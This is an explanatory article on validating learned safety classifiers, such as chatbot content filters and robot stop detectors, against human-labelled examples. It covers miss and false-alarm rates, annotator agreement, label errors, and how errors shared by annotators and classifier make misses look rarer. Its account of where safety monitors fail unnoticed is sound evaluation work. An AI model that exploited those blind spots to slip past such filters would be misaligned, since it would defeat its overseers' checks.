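# Validating a learned safety classifier against human-labelled examples, and finding the errors that go unnoticed

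## What a safety classifier does and what its errors cost

A safety classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into safe and unsafe. A case may be a message to a chatbot, an image, an action that a program is about to take, or the position and speed of a robot. Developers train the model on examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A larger system then lets through the cases classified as safe and either blocks the others or sends them to a human reviewer. Validating the classifier means comparing its outputs with human labels on examples it was not trained on, and estimating from the comparison how often it will be wrong in use.

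A safety classifier can stop something harmless or let something harmful through. People tend to notice the first kind of error but often miss the second, which causes much of the difficulty of validation.

### From a case to a verdict

A classifier normally produces a number before it produces a verdict. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, an open model of the same name from the AI developer Reflection for reviewing logged chatbot conversations. A language model reads the conversation up to the end of the message under review and represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. A final layer takes weighted sums of that list to give 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in Reflection's policy. If any score reaches 0.5, the message counts as unsafe.

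Here the threshold is 0.5, and the operator can change it. The classifier flags the cases it calls unsafe and passes the rest. With a higher threshold, the filter stops fewer harmless messages but passes more harmful ones. When Ovalle and colleagues set the threshold so that the model flagged at most 5% of the safe items in their own test set, it caught 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests, missing roughly one harmful request in five. A lower threshold would have caught more of those requests but also sent reviewers more harmless text.

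There is no general reason to set the threshold at 0.5. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B did best with a threshold of about 0.1 and got worse as it rose. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to treat 0.5 as a starting point and to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations. Such a sample is called a calibration set. Developers keep it separate from the training set, which is used to fit the model, and the test set, which is used to measure the finished classifier's errors. Measuring errors on examples already used to fit the model or choose the threshold usually makes the errors look rarer than they are.

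### Why people train a classifier instead of writing a rule

Safety classifiers have to be learned from examples because nobody has defined "unsafe" text precisely enough for a computer to check for it directly. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran 13 models on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. One item is a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children. It contains no slurs or profanity, so a list of forbidden words would pass it, and so did one of the models, OLMo-2-7B. Another item describes coming out to one's parents as hard and freeing. Two models flagged it, although it is harmless. Most people would easily judge both items correctly.

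Biology is harder, because the same work can serve good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic writes rules for its biology filter in ordinary language and uses them to develop training examples. The model trained on those examples, rather than the rules themselves, determines the filter's actual boundary.

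The most familiar safety classifiers filter a chatbot's text or images, but a safety classifier can also be a detector that stops a robot before it fails. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out that it is hard to encode how a surgical robot should handle soft tissue, and that people differ in how fast they will let a drone fly near them. But a person can still say "stop", so in their method someone watches runs of the robot, often in simulation, and ends any run that looks unsafe. The system stores the state in which each of those runs ended. In operation, it uses the distance from the robot's current state to the nearest stored one as its score, and raises an alert when that distance falls below a threshold.

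This can work with surprisingly little data. In one simulation, Feldman and colleagues took a drone controller that had hit obstacles in 52% of its demonstration flights, and built the detector from 25 unsafe flights together with safe ones. With the detector in place, 50 test flights produced no collision. (Collisions supplied the labels here, so no human judgement was at stake, and with so poor a controller the alert necessarily went off often.)

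In the remaining, more abstract setting, an engineer may want to prove something about a whole system. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of proving that a chatbot gives harmful responses in less than 1% of cases. No formula decides whether a response is harmful, so the proof relies on a learned classifier, and the engineer uses labelled examples to estimate how far to trust it. A proof or probability bound that takes the classifier's verdict as an input is called a downstream guarantee. If the guarantee assumes that passed cases are safe, a single unsafe case that the classifier passes can invalidate it.

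Training on examples has a price in all three settings. Testers of ordinary software can check it against a specification of what it should do. A learned model has no meaningful specification of that kind, as the chapter *Safety* in an online Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine-learning systems observes, and the chapter's advice is to treat every such model as an unreliable component and to design the rest of the system accordingly. What remains to check the classifier against is the reference label, the human judgement on each test case. (The judgement behind the training labels need not be human. For Iris Content Guard a panel of language models did the marking, and the developers compared a sample of it with human annotators.)

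### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

A hypothetical chatbot filter classifies 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are unsafe. It passes 5% of the unsafe cases and flags 1% of the safe ones. Each case falls into one of four cells: unsafe and flagged, unsafe and passed, safe and flagged, or safe and passed.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 (false alarms) | 10,940 |
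| Passed | 50 (misses) | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is an unsafe case that the classifier passes. A false alarm, or false positive, is a safe case that it flags. The usual measures are all ratios of numbers in this table, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

| Measure | What it divides | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Prevalence | unsafe cases by all cases | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
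| Miss rate (one minus recall) | misses by unsafe cases | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms by safe cases | 9,990 / 999,000 = 1% |
| Precision | unsafe flagged cases by all flagged cases | 950 / 10,940 = 8.7% |
| Unsafe share among passes (false omission rate) | misses by all passed cases | 50 / 989,060 = 0.005% |

The miss rate of 5% and the unsafe share among passes of 0.005% both refer to the same 50 cases. An operator could truthfully say that 99.995% of what the filter passes is safe, but 99.9% would be safe with no filter at all, because unsafe cases are rare. Their rarity doesn't make the miss rate look better, because the miss rate is calculated only from unsafe cases.

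Precision is low for the same reason. The classifier wrongly flags only one safe case in a hundred, but there are 999 safe cases for every unsafe one, so more than nine flags in ten are false alarms. If the evaluators had tested it on 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe cases, the same error rates would have produced 950 correct flags and 10 false alarms, a precision of 99%.

### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. For this classifier it is (950 + 989,010) / 1,000,000, or 99.0%. Passing everything would be right in 999,000 cases out of a million, so switching the filter off would raise accuracy to 99.9%.

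Accuracy also barely changes when the errors that matter most become more common. If the filter missed 500 of the 1,000 unsafe cases instead of 50, its accuracy would fall from 98.996% to 98.951%, and both round to 99.0%.

Many test sets avoid the first problem by including about as many harmful items as harmless ones. Hu did this, but accuracy still didn't show whether each model tended to miss harmful items or flag harmless ones. GPT-4.1-mini was right on 84.7% of items and Gemma-2-9B on 82.7%, but GPT-4.1-mini missed 24.9% of harmful items, while Gemma missed 7.5% and raised many more false alarms. At the extremes, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Two filters built specifically for moderation also missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types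 of harm.

Researchers often report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters on reasoning models, describes it as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgements. That seems too generous, because F1 depends on prevalence, as precision does. The filter in the running example has an F1 of 0.97 on the balanced test of 2,000 cases and 0.16 on the million cases in use. F1 can also hide large differences between models on the same test. Ovalle and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Iris Content Guard had nearly the same F1 on requests, 88.5% and 88.8%. When each model was limited to flagging at most 5% of safe items, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful requests and Iris Content Guard caught 78.6%.

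A better approach is to keep the two error rates separate and to say openly what each error costs. Hu uses the formula

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where π is the prevalence, FA the false alarm rate, Miss the miss rate, and λ the number of false alarms that do as much damage as one miss. R is then the average cost per case. With λ = 1 it is simply one minus accuracy, so anyone who ranks classifiers by accuracy has in effect decided that a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

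For the running example, R is 0.00999 + 0.00005λ, and for the filter that passes everything it is 0.001λ. The two are equal when λ is about 10.5, so the classifier is worth having only if one miss does more harm than ten or eleven false alarms. No test set can supply λ. A miss that might help somebody build a weapon easily does that much harm, but a missed rude joke may not.

The best choice of classifier depends on how much weight misses and false alarms are given. Hu found that when harmful content made up 5% or less of the total and both errors counted equally, OLMo-2-7B made the fewest errors of the general-purpose models. It missed more than half of the harmful content, but its low false alarm rate, about 10%, outweighed those misses. In the running example, where 0.1% of content is harmful, Hu's error rates imply that one miss must count as much as about 194 false alarms before the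 larger Qwen2.5-32B, which missed under 9% of harmful content, becomes the better choice.

### False alarms get noticed and misses do not

The two errors also differ in who notices them. A reviewer who opens a false alarm sees that the case is harmless. A user whose innocent question is refused is annoyed and may complain.

A safety classifier's false alarms can quickly attract public attention, as they did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with a filter that sent almost every biology question to a less capable model. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The next day, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained filter that had cut these diversions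 by about 85% in its testing.

In the same announcement, the company says it verified that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. That may well be true, but the announcement gives no figure for misses. Users could not have supplied one, because anyone who obtained a dangerous answer had every reason to keep quiet, unlike people who lost answers about their lab results. Where complaints are the main source of feedback, an operator is therefore under pressure to flag less, with no comparable pressure to flag more.

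Some misses are discovered later. A robot may crash visibly, though by then the detector has already failed to give a warning. A user may report an abusive message that the filter passed. But when the classifier issues its verdict, a miss looks exactly like a correct pass. In the running example, the 50 misses are mixed in with 989,010 safe cases that received the same verdict. Only one passed case in nearly 20,000 is a miss, so finding them takes a deliberate search.

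Studying the flagged cases more carefully does not reveal how many unsafe cases the classifier missed. Suppose reviewers read all 10,940 flagged cases without making a mistake. They find 950 unsafe cases and 9,990 false alarms, so they know the precision exactly. Now suppose the million cases had included 1,900 unsafe ones, and the classifier had caught the same 950. It would have missed 950 unsafe cases instead of 50, a miss rate of 50% instead of 5%. The reviewers would still see the same 950 unsafe cases, along with 9,981 false alarms, nine fewer than before.

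## Collecting human labels and measuring their errors

To measure a classifier's miss rate, an evaluator has to know which test cases are unsafe, and can rely only on the annotators' labels. Annotators overlook things, misread their instructions and disagree about what counts as unsafe. Their errors can make the measured miss rate several times the true rate, or only a fraction of it. A labelling project therefore also has to estimate how often its labels are wrong.

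### Writing down what counts as unsafe

Labelling starts with a document that defines "unsafe", and it has to begin by stating exactly what the annotators are judging. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Raters were asked whether the chatbot's reply was safe, but some consistently answered "unsafe" because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had handled it well.

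Most other disputes are about cases that the definition doesn't clearly cover. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. In DICES, raters disagreed about replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, and about friendly follow-up questions on a harmful topic. The experts who supplied the dataset's reference labels called both safe, but the policy was unclear on them. Each such case belongs in the document, with its label and the reason for it.

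Boundary cases are most informative when they come in pairs that differ in one respect. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built many such pairs for JudiBench, a benchmark for filters that process images as well as text. For example, given an image of a damaged lifting sling, the filter should warn a user who wants to lift a load with it, but allow the request if the user wants the sling for a lesson in which nothing is lifted.

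Labels also depend on which answers the form offers. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. A language model graded each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation, and put 113 of them under "brand voice" because no other heading fitted better. An automatic gate that did not use the grades then passed all 220 conversations. A human annotator using the same form would also have had no better heading for these faults.

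It also helps to let annotators answer "not sure". Otherwise they have to guess when they can't tell, and those guesses can't be separated from real judgements in the data. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offered this option in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, where annotators compared a driving program's planned path with an expert's and said whether the program's path added any danger.

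### Training, blind labels and adjudication

Annotators need practice before their labels are used. In the same driving study, five people labelled 151 scenes. The three project researchers reached 79% overlap. The other two were less consistent because they found it hard to picture the car's motion from a path drawn over a camera image. Some of the researchers' agreement may come from having designed the question together, so trained outsiders would have tested the instructions better.

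Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller routine in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, which introduces the GuardZoo benchmark. Their annotators studied the categories of harm, labelled trial cases and had to pass an exam. The researchers checked a first batch of 200 conversations themselves and sent poor work back. After that, auditors inspected a random sample of new labels every day.

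At least two people should then label each case without seeing each other's labels or the classifier's verdict. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of showing annotators a suggested answer in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, for which they relabelled four well-known image datasets. Annotators named objects with and without a suggestion. In some datasets the suggestion clearly influenced their answers, but in KITTI the effect was weak or absent. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own labels, because the form showed annotators the verdict of the model they were checking. Annotators who see a safety classifier's "pass" beside subtly unsafe cases will probably label more of them safe, and the classifier's misses on those cases will not be counted.

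People also overlook things without any prompting. Experts who reviewed samples of the four image datasets found that the original labels missed between 11% and 42% of the visible objects, though the highest figure includes objects in areas that the original scheme deliberately ignored. Objects with the wrong name were much rarer. One harmful sentence in a long transcript is probably as easy to overlook as a small car in a street scene. To find missing objects, Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators what others had already marked and asked them to add whatever was missing. Because this step isn't blind, it should come after the independent labels have been recorded.

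Somebody must then settle the disagreements. For JudiBench, a lead adjudicator and a language model each proposed a label for every disputed case, and three annotators who had not worked on that case voted without knowing which proposal came from the model. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter method in one round of their review, in which a second reviewer tried to refute every fault the first had reported. Of the 147 reported faults, 85 survived. This check removes faults reported in error but can't find any the first reviewer missed.

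A useful record keeps each annotator's original label alongside the final decision, the reason for it, and the version of the definition in force. It should also show which way each label was corrected, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) did for *ATBench*, a set of 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools. Two reviewers checked every record and a third resolved disputes. They changed only five safe/unsafe labels, four of them from unsafe to safe, but made 165 corrections to the finer labels that describe the cause and type of harm. Five changes in 1,000 records do not show that the safe/unsafe labels were 99.5% right, because the reviewers were checking existing labels rather than labelling blind, and a program had generated each record from a plan that fixed the outcome in advance.

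### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two annotators label alike. It can be high for a bad reason. If almost everything is safe, two people who mark nearly everything safe without reading it will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would agree if each gave out as many unsafe labels as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

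Suppose two annotators each recognise 90% of unsafe cases and wrongly mark 1% of safe ones as unsafe, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows the expected results for a balanced set and for one where 1% of cases are unsafe.

| | 1,000 cases, half unsafe | 10,000 cases, 1% unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both say unsafe | 405 | 82 |
| Only one says unsafe | 100 | 214 |
| Both say safe | 495 | 9,704 |
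| Observed agreement | 90.0% | 97.9% |
| Chance agreement | 50.4% | 96.3% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.42 |

In the balanced set, each annotator calls 45.5% of cases unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.455² + 0.545², or 50.4%, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.80. In the other set, each calls only 1.89% unsafe, which raises chance agreement to 96.3%. Even good annotators have little room to exceed that, so kappa falls by almost half although neither annotator has become any worse.

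This also happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 shared answers were "yes". If the shared answers had been 27 "yes" and 26 "no", the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.77.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the common complaint that kappa understates agreement on rare categories. That is a good reason not to compare kappas from test sets with different shares of unsafe cases, but in a safety test a low kappa is also a useful warning. In the right-hand column, each annotator correctly labels 90 of the 100 unsafe cases but also labels 1% of the 9,900 safe cases as unsafe, so 99 of their 189 unsafe labels are wrong. The other annotator agrees with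 only 82 of the 189. An evaluator should report that share, here 43%, next to kappa and the raw agreement.

For JudiBench, a recent project, pairs of annotators from a pool of five chose independently between four actions (allow, warn, review and refuse). Even with a shared set of written rules, they disagreed on about 4,000 of 27,819 labels before adjudication (85.5% agreement, kappa 0.755).

The GuardZoo team took 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets and had three language models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) label each one safe or unsafe and name the categories of harm. The team accepted the label when all three models agreed on both points, and sent the other 12,327 conversations (38%) to human experts. Some of these disagreements were only about the category, so the models disagreed about safety in fewer than 38% of the conversations.

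Oesterling and colleagues compared five models on the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, a widely used collection of questions and chatbot answers. Any two models gave conflicting safe/unsafe labels on 10–20% of the samples, even when both came from the same developer. The models in both projects were small or are now old, so current ones may well agree more often.

### Disagreement as error and as difference of opinion

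The traditional way to settle a disputed case is by majority vote, which makes sense if every case has one right label and disagreement is just noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how researchers came to doubt this assumption. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from ambiguity in the material. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, whereas the effects of simple carelessness would have averaged out.

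Raters disagree on safety labels partly because they differ on what counts as harmful. In one DICES conversation, a chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Oesterling and colleagues found that college-educated raters called this unsafe because it was medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less called it safe. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that treating the combined label as the truth is especially dangerous in safety-critical work, because raters' demographics predict disagreement in DICES. However, according to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that a rater's own habits and moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do, but data on these traits is expensive to collect.

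The two views fit different cases, so an evaluator needs to be able to tell the cases apart. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish disagreements between labellers caused by mistakes in carrying out the task, by unclear policy and by differing values. Training reduces mistakes, and a better definition removes ambiguity. Differing values remain after both, so somebody has to decide whose judgement the classifier should follow. If the labels are settled by majority vote, that decision is made without anyone noticing. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear wording and differing values are often hard to tell apart, since clarifying a rule usually means taking a side.

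The choice directly affects the miss rate. Suppose three annotators label a test set. All three call 1,000 cases unsafe, two call another 300 unsafe, and only one calls a further 200 unsafe. The classifier passes 30 cases from the first group, 60 from the second and 80 from the third.

| Which cases count as unsafe | Passed / unsafe | Measured miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only those on which all three agree | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |
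| Those with a majority | 90 / 1,300 | 6.9% |
| Those that any annotator calls unsafe | 170 / 1,500 | 11.3% |

An evaluator who drops the disputed cases as unreliable will report 3.0%. Cases that labellers dispute tend to be difficult for classifiers too, so dropping them removes many of the misses. It is better to report all three figures and say which one matches the written policy.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took both approaches in *SafeAtlas-VL*, a dataset of 1.5 million image-based examples labelled by models. For the images alone, they kept an example only if two models agreed. For requests and replies, they used three models and converted their votes into a five-level scale from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, with disputed cases in the middle. They then asked people which of two examples was riskier. When the two were on different levels, people contradicted the scale's order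 only about 11% of the time, so the models' disagreement carried information about risk.

### How label errors change the measured miss rate

For cases that do have a right answer, the effect of label errors can be worked out exactly. Let π be the prevalence, m the true miss rate and f the false alarm rate. Let a be the share of unsafe cases that annotators label safe, and b the share of safe cases that they label unsafe. If the annotators' errors are unrelated to the classifier's, then

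measured miss rate = [π(1 − a)m + (1 − π)b(1 − f)] / [π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b]

The denominator counts all examples labelled unsafe, and the numerator counts those that the classifier passed. Some of the passed examples are unsafe ones that the annotators recognised and the classifier missed. The rest are safe examples that the annotators mislabelled as unsafe, and the classifier correctly passes nearly all examples of this kind.

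In a hypothetical set of 100,000 cases, 1,000 are unsafe and 99,000 are safe. The classifier has a true miss rate of 8% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The annotators recognise every unsafe case but wrongly label 0.5% of the safe ones, or 495 cases, as unsafe. The classifier passes 80 of the unsafe cases and about 490 of the mislabelled safe ones, so the measured miss rate is (80 + 490) / (1,000 + 495), or 38%.

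Mislabelling one safe case in 200 has made the classifier look almost five times as bad as it is. The distortion grows as unsafe cases become rarer. In the previous section's chatbot filter, where 0.1% of cases are unsafe, the same labelling error would turn a true miss rate of 5% into a measured 83%. On a test set of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe cases, the measured miss rate would be 5.5%.

Overlooked unsafe cases have a much smaller effect, provided the annotators overlook them at random. If b is zero, the factor (1 − a) cancels and the measured rate equals the true one. The sample has fewer labelled unsafe cases, but those the annotators found are still typical.

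The wrong labels that inflate the rate are easy to find because they are concentrated among the apparent misses. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) shows how strong this concentration can be, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had relabelled by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. In the example above, an expert would need to recheck only 570 apparent misses to find the 490 bad labels and bring the measured rate back to 8%.

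Rechecking only a classifier's apparent errors can make it look better but never worse. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual inspection of a safety classifier's errors on five benchmarks. It found that many came from ambiguous or wrong labels, and concludes that the true false alarm rate is lower than the benchmark results indicate. That is probably right for the cases examined. But inspecting only errors would not find unsafe cases that both the annotators and the classifier had called safe, because those count as correct. A fair recheck also includes a random sample of cases where the label and the classifier's verdict agree.

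### Correcting for known label errors

If the annotators' error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them without finding the individual mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in a few lines. If ρ is the true share of unsafe cases in some group and p is the share labelled unsafe, then p = (1 − a)ρ + b(1 − ρ). Solving for ρ gives

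ρ = (p − b) / (1 − a − b)

An expert panel relabels a random sample of the cases to estimate a and b. To calculate a miss rate, the evaluator applies the formula separately to the passed and the flagged cases.

In the example, the classifier passes 98,090 cases, and annotators label 570 of them unsafe, so p is 0.581%. With a = 0 and b = 0.5%, the formula gives a true unsafe share of 0.082%, or 80 cases. The same calculation for the 1,910 flagged cases gives 920 unsafe cases. The corrected miss rate is therefore 80 / 1,000, or 8%, which is correct.

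The answer is sensitive to error in b because it depends on the small difference between 0.581% and 0.5%. If the panel's sample had put b at 0.4%, the corrected number of misses would be 178 and the miss rate 16%. With b at 0.6%, the number of misses would be −19, which is impossible. Sampling error alone can easily shift the estimate of b that far unless the panel rechecks many thousands of safe cases.

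The correction is also unreliable when the labels are poor. Its denominator, 1 − a − b, is known as Youden's J, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 when safe and unsafe cases are equally likely to be labelled "unsafe". Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before trusting any corrected figure, because the variance of the estimate grows as 1/J². At a J of 0.2, an error of one percentage point in p becomes five points in the corrected estimate. Fiedler also cites older work in epidemiology which found that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one. Even with a high J, the correction can still be fragile if unsafe cases are very rare, as they are among the passes in the example, where J is 0.995.

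Published studies have had these problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used the method to correct a model's verdicts on whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate corresponding to b was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. That may be harmless when estimating how often two reviewers make similar comments, but in a safety test it would mean reporting that no unsafe cases got through when the labels were too noisy to tell.

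Zhang and colleagues encountered the extreme case in a batch of 100 conversations, where the automatic gate flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A labeller that never labels anything unsafe has a = 1 and b = 0, so the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

### Errors that annotators and classifier share

Everything so far relies on the annotators' errors being unrelated to the classifier's, but they are often related. Both can miss a veiled threat or an unfamiliar slang term. If the same annotators labelled the training set, the classifier was also trained on their mistakes.

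Suppose 100 cases are unsafe. Annotators overlook 10 of them and the classifier misses 8, and six cases are on both lists.

| 100 unsafe cases | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| Passed | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a test set contains 100 unsafe cases. The classifier misses eight and the annotators miss ten, and both miss six of the same cases. The evaluator sees 90 unsafe cases and two misses, so the measured miss rate is 2.2% when the true rate is 8%. The six cases that both missed count as correct passes, and the four that only the classifier caught count as false alarms. If the annotators had missed ten cases at random, those would have included about one of the classifier's eight misses, and the measured rate would have stayed close to 8%.

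*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates this problem with a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of infections and the reference test detects only 50%, with no false positives from the reference. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, comparing the new test with the reference still gives the correct 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to detect 96%. For a safety classifier, this would be equivalent to a true miss rate of 20% appearing as 4%.

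The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help here. Suppose an expert panel has correctly found that annotators overlook 10% of unsafe cases. Dividing by 0.9 turns the two observed misses into 2.2 and the 88 observed catches into 97.8, so the miss rate stays at 2.2%. The correction scales both numbers by the same factor, but the annotators overlooked 4 of the 92 unsafe cases the classifier flagged and 6 of the 8 it passed. An evaluator who knew that annotators recognized only 25% of the passed unsafe cases could recover the correct number of misses, since 2 / 0.25 = 8. But to know that percentage, someone must already have found the six overlooked cases.

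More elaborate corrections have a similar problem. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several in simulation, and all performed poorly when the test and the reference made related errors. Related errors can also bias comparisons between classifiers. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test shared its errors with the reference and the other did not. A classifier trained on the annotators' own labels could share their errors and so look better than it should against a classifier trained on other data.

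Reference labels from a source with different weaknesses can help. Specialists may recognise what general annotators overlook, and native speakers may catch slang that others read as harmless. Sometimes the label can come from an event instead of a person's judgement. Feldman and colleagues labelled their drone flights using collisions, which occur whether or not anyone notices a warning sign.

### When models do the labelling

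Language models can label far more cases than people can, and fatigue doesn't affect their labels. They now commonly annotate training data and serve as graders in published reports. Statisticians have adapted the Rogan-Gladen method to them. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a smaller set of human labels to estimate the model's error rates.

Those error rates can be large. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, since superseded, on their agent records, it recognised 87% of the unsafe ones. Their figures imply that it also called about 40% of the safe ones unsafe. If labels with these error rates were used to test the filter in the running example, and the labelling errors were unrelated to the filter's own, its measured miss rate on a balanced test set would be about 34% instead of 5%. Newer models probably label more accurately, but an evaluator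 has to measure their error rates on the material being labelled.

Using error rates measured on other data can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade biology answers from two other models. The grader's J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09, hardly better than guessing, for answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler corrected both sets of grades with error rates measured on only one model's answers, a comparison could favour the worse model with high confidence.

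Shared errors are a bigger worry when models supply the reference labels than when people do. Developers often train safety classifiers on labels from language models, as with Iris Content Guard, and many classifiers are adapted language models. If a similar model supplies the reference labels, it may well miss the same cases as the classifier, and the measured miss rate will be too low. Adding more models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

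GuardZoo, for example, sent only the disputed conversations to human experts. This was a sensible way to use expensive experts, but the other 20,133 labels, 62% of the benchmark, were accepted because the three models agreed on them. If all three were wrong on 1% of those, about 200 wrong labels remain, and a classifier built on a similar model would probably get the same cases wrong. Having people label a random sample of the agreed cases blind would give an estimate of that number.

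Wang and colleagues had people check 4,500 of their model-labelled examples, spread over 15 categories of harm, and found that 94.3% were labelled correctly. That accuracy is respectable for training data but may be too low for a test set. If 5.7% of safe cases were labelled unsafe, a filter with a true miss rate of 5% would appear to miss about 10% on a balanced test.

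## Training the classifier on labelled examples

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Unsafe examples are usually rare, so a classifier can match nearly all the labels and still miss most of the unsafe examples. Developers therefore give unsafe examples extra weight, look for more of them, and retrain on the ones the classifier missed. They also have to keep information about the test cases out of training.

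### The loss function

For each labelled example, the training program compares the model's score with the label and shifts the model's internal settings slightly so that the score moves towards the label. The measure of how wrong a score is, called the loss, is usually cross-entropy. If p is the score and y is 1 for an example labelled unsafe and 0 for one labelled safe, then

loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

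Only one of the two terms is non-zero for each example. An unsafe example has a loss of 0.11 if it scores 0.9, 0.69 if it scores 0.5 and 4.6 if it scores 0.01. Training minimises the average loss over all examples. If a share q of the examples that the model cannot distinguish are unsafe, the average loss on them is lowest when their score p equals q, so a well-trained model's scores can be read as probabilities.

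The loss is calculated as if every label were correct. If an annotator marked an unsafe example as safe, training lowers the example's unsafety score, and the adjustment is stronger the higher that score was.

Ovalle and colleagues trained 14 scores at once, one per category of harm. A missing label didn't always mean that a category didn't apply, since a message labelled as fraud may well belong under illegal activity too. They therefore left unlabelled categories out of the loss, except that each harmful message could count as a negative example for at most one category, chosen because it was unrelated to the labelled ones. For models that write their verdict as text, such as those Mo and colleagues trained, the same loss applies to each word or word fragment of the correct verdict.

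### Weights and thresholds

In the chatbot filter with one unsafe case in a thousand, a model that gave every case a score of 0.001 would have an average loss of only 0.008. It would have learned how rare unsafe cases are and nothing else. A common remedy is to multiply the loss on unsafe examples by a weight w. For a group of similar cases of which a share q is unsafe, the best score is then

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

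This reaches 0.5 when q = 1/(1 + w). With a weight of 10 and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags anything with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being unsafe. An unweighted classifier with its threshold at 1/11 would flag the same cases. If one miss does as much damage as λ false alarms, flagging does less expected damage than passing whenever q exceeds 1/(1 + λ), so the natural choice of weight is w = λ.

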